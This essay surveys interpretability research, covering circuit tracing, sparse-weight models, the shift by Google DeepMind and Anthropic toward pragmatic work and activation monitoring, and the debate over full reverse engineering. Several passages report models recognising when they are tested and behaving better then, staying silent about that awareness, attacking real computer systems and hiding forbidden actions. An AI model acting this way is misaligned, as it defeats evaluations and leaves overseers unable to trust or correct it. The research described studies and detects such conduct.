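In July 2025, Anthropic published a toy model of how transcoders can be unfaithful and a method for adding explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making graphs of open models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which describes the library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. A graph without an intervention is only a hypothesis about the original model. The library also includes tools for interventions, so other researchers can now run their own tests.

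### Sparse weights and single neurons

Researchers can train a model to be easier to understand from the start, instead of approximating an existing model with a simpler one. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Pruning such a model to the parts needed for one task leaves a small circuit made of the network's own parts.

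One of their circuits closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP neuron responds to any quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. This describes a small algorithm completely, including why the head attends to the opening mark. An attribution graph with frozen attention does not explain that step.

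Across their tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. But sparse models need far more training compute to reach the same ability. Larger sparse models improved the balance between ability and interpretability, but the team had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Studying a sparse model also doesn't directly explain the much larger models people use. To connect the two, the researchers trained some sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations, but these results are preliminary. The maps also bring back the problem of replacement models, since the two networks might compute the same thing differently.

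Circuits made of MLP neurons avoid that problem because they don't require a second network. Transluce found that they can be as small as circuits made of SAE features, which weakens one of the main reasons for training replacement units. Cammarata objects more generally that researchers who study a reconstruction usually end up ignoring the original network.

Ameisen and colleagues accept that their procedure can also give useful results with neurons instead of a CLT. They chose the CLT because they found its circuits clearer and smaller, enough to justify the initial effort. In their comparison on general text, a CLT also matched the original model's output better than deleting every neuron activation below a threshold did. This doesn't directly conflict with Transluce's results, which measured circuits for particular tasks. Neurons are faithful units by definition, but someone still has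 to describe what each one contributes and explain attention separately.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer have complete accounts of models as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which uses sparse autoencoders as a case study. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. It now considers this a tactical mistake. Lower error was clearly better, but nobody knew how low it needed to be or what a given improvement would let researchers do.

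The team learned more when it tried to use the features. It found, for example, that linear probes were better at recognising harmful requests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda says that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but that SAEs are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is happening and need ideas. Attribution graphs are mainly meant for that second use, so the disappointing results with classifiers are only weak evidence against them.

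Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability does not involve a circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers calculated the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

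Subtracting a vector is closely related to activation patching and shares some of its weaknesses. The vector can carry more than the intended concept or push activations outside their normal range, so the 8% may differ from the rate in real use. The result still showed that the original 0% could not be trusted, and the team did not need to know how the model recognises a test to establish this.

Google DeepMind's team now chooses a concrete task that it can measure on current models and that tracks a longer-term safety goal. Nanda allows for curiosity-driven research, but his team aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to a result that such a task can confirm. The team argues that this approach is more practical now because current models show behaviours, such as recognising when they are being tested, that researchers previously could not study. It considers near-complete reverse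 engineering far out of reach, but it does not rule out eventual success or ask others to stop trying.

One critic replied in the comments that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs by predicting their effects. The discovery of curve detectors gives this some support, since it had no obvious application. But circuits researchers also believed several explanations until someone tested them on a different task, and the team's approach is meant to prevent such mistakes.

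### Anthropic's shift towards monitoring

A year later, the Anthropic team that had developed attribution graphs described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but had had more success translating internal activity into text.

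Lindsey's other reasons come from how models have changed. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems, which makes it more urgent to read its activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators need to establish quickly what led to the behaviour.

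*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the newer kind. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must have carried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

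Training rewards these descriptions only for accurate reconstruction, not for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Investigators can also learn from a description what information an activation carries without learning how the model computed it or whether later layers use it, though patching can test whether they do. For monitoring, however, a method that often works on any activation is more useful than detailed graphs that satisfactorily explain a quarter of prompts. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

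The team's recent smaller projects show the same emphasis. In October 2026, for example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the J-lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave noisy readings. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas example, but it doesn't trace the connections between them.

### The case for continuing

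Gao, who worked on the sparse models, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that the field has made steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously tested. The quotation-mark circuit is a good example, but the obvious objection is that it is small and explains one narrow behaviour in a small model built for the purpose.

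Fully understanding a large model may not be a coherent goal for one person. To be certain of the answer to a single question, such as whether the model would ever hide a security flaw, researchers would have to rule out every other mechanism that could change the answer. Backup heads and copy suppression show how hard this is even when GPT-2 small is only choosing between two names. A weaker goal is more realistic, namely explanations that hold up better than those from simple classifiers, but it is much closer to what the pragmatic teams want.

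*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* seeks a position between the two camps. It agrees that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data, and proposes training a system to predict a model's behaviour from its activations by way of a short list of concepts. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks the ambitious goal has become more realistic because AI agents can now run very large numbers of experiments on neurons. Agents could take over much of the labour that limits attribution graphs, such as labelling and grouping features. They would still need a test to distinguish correct explanations from plausible ones, and for attribution graphs that test is still an intervention on the original model.
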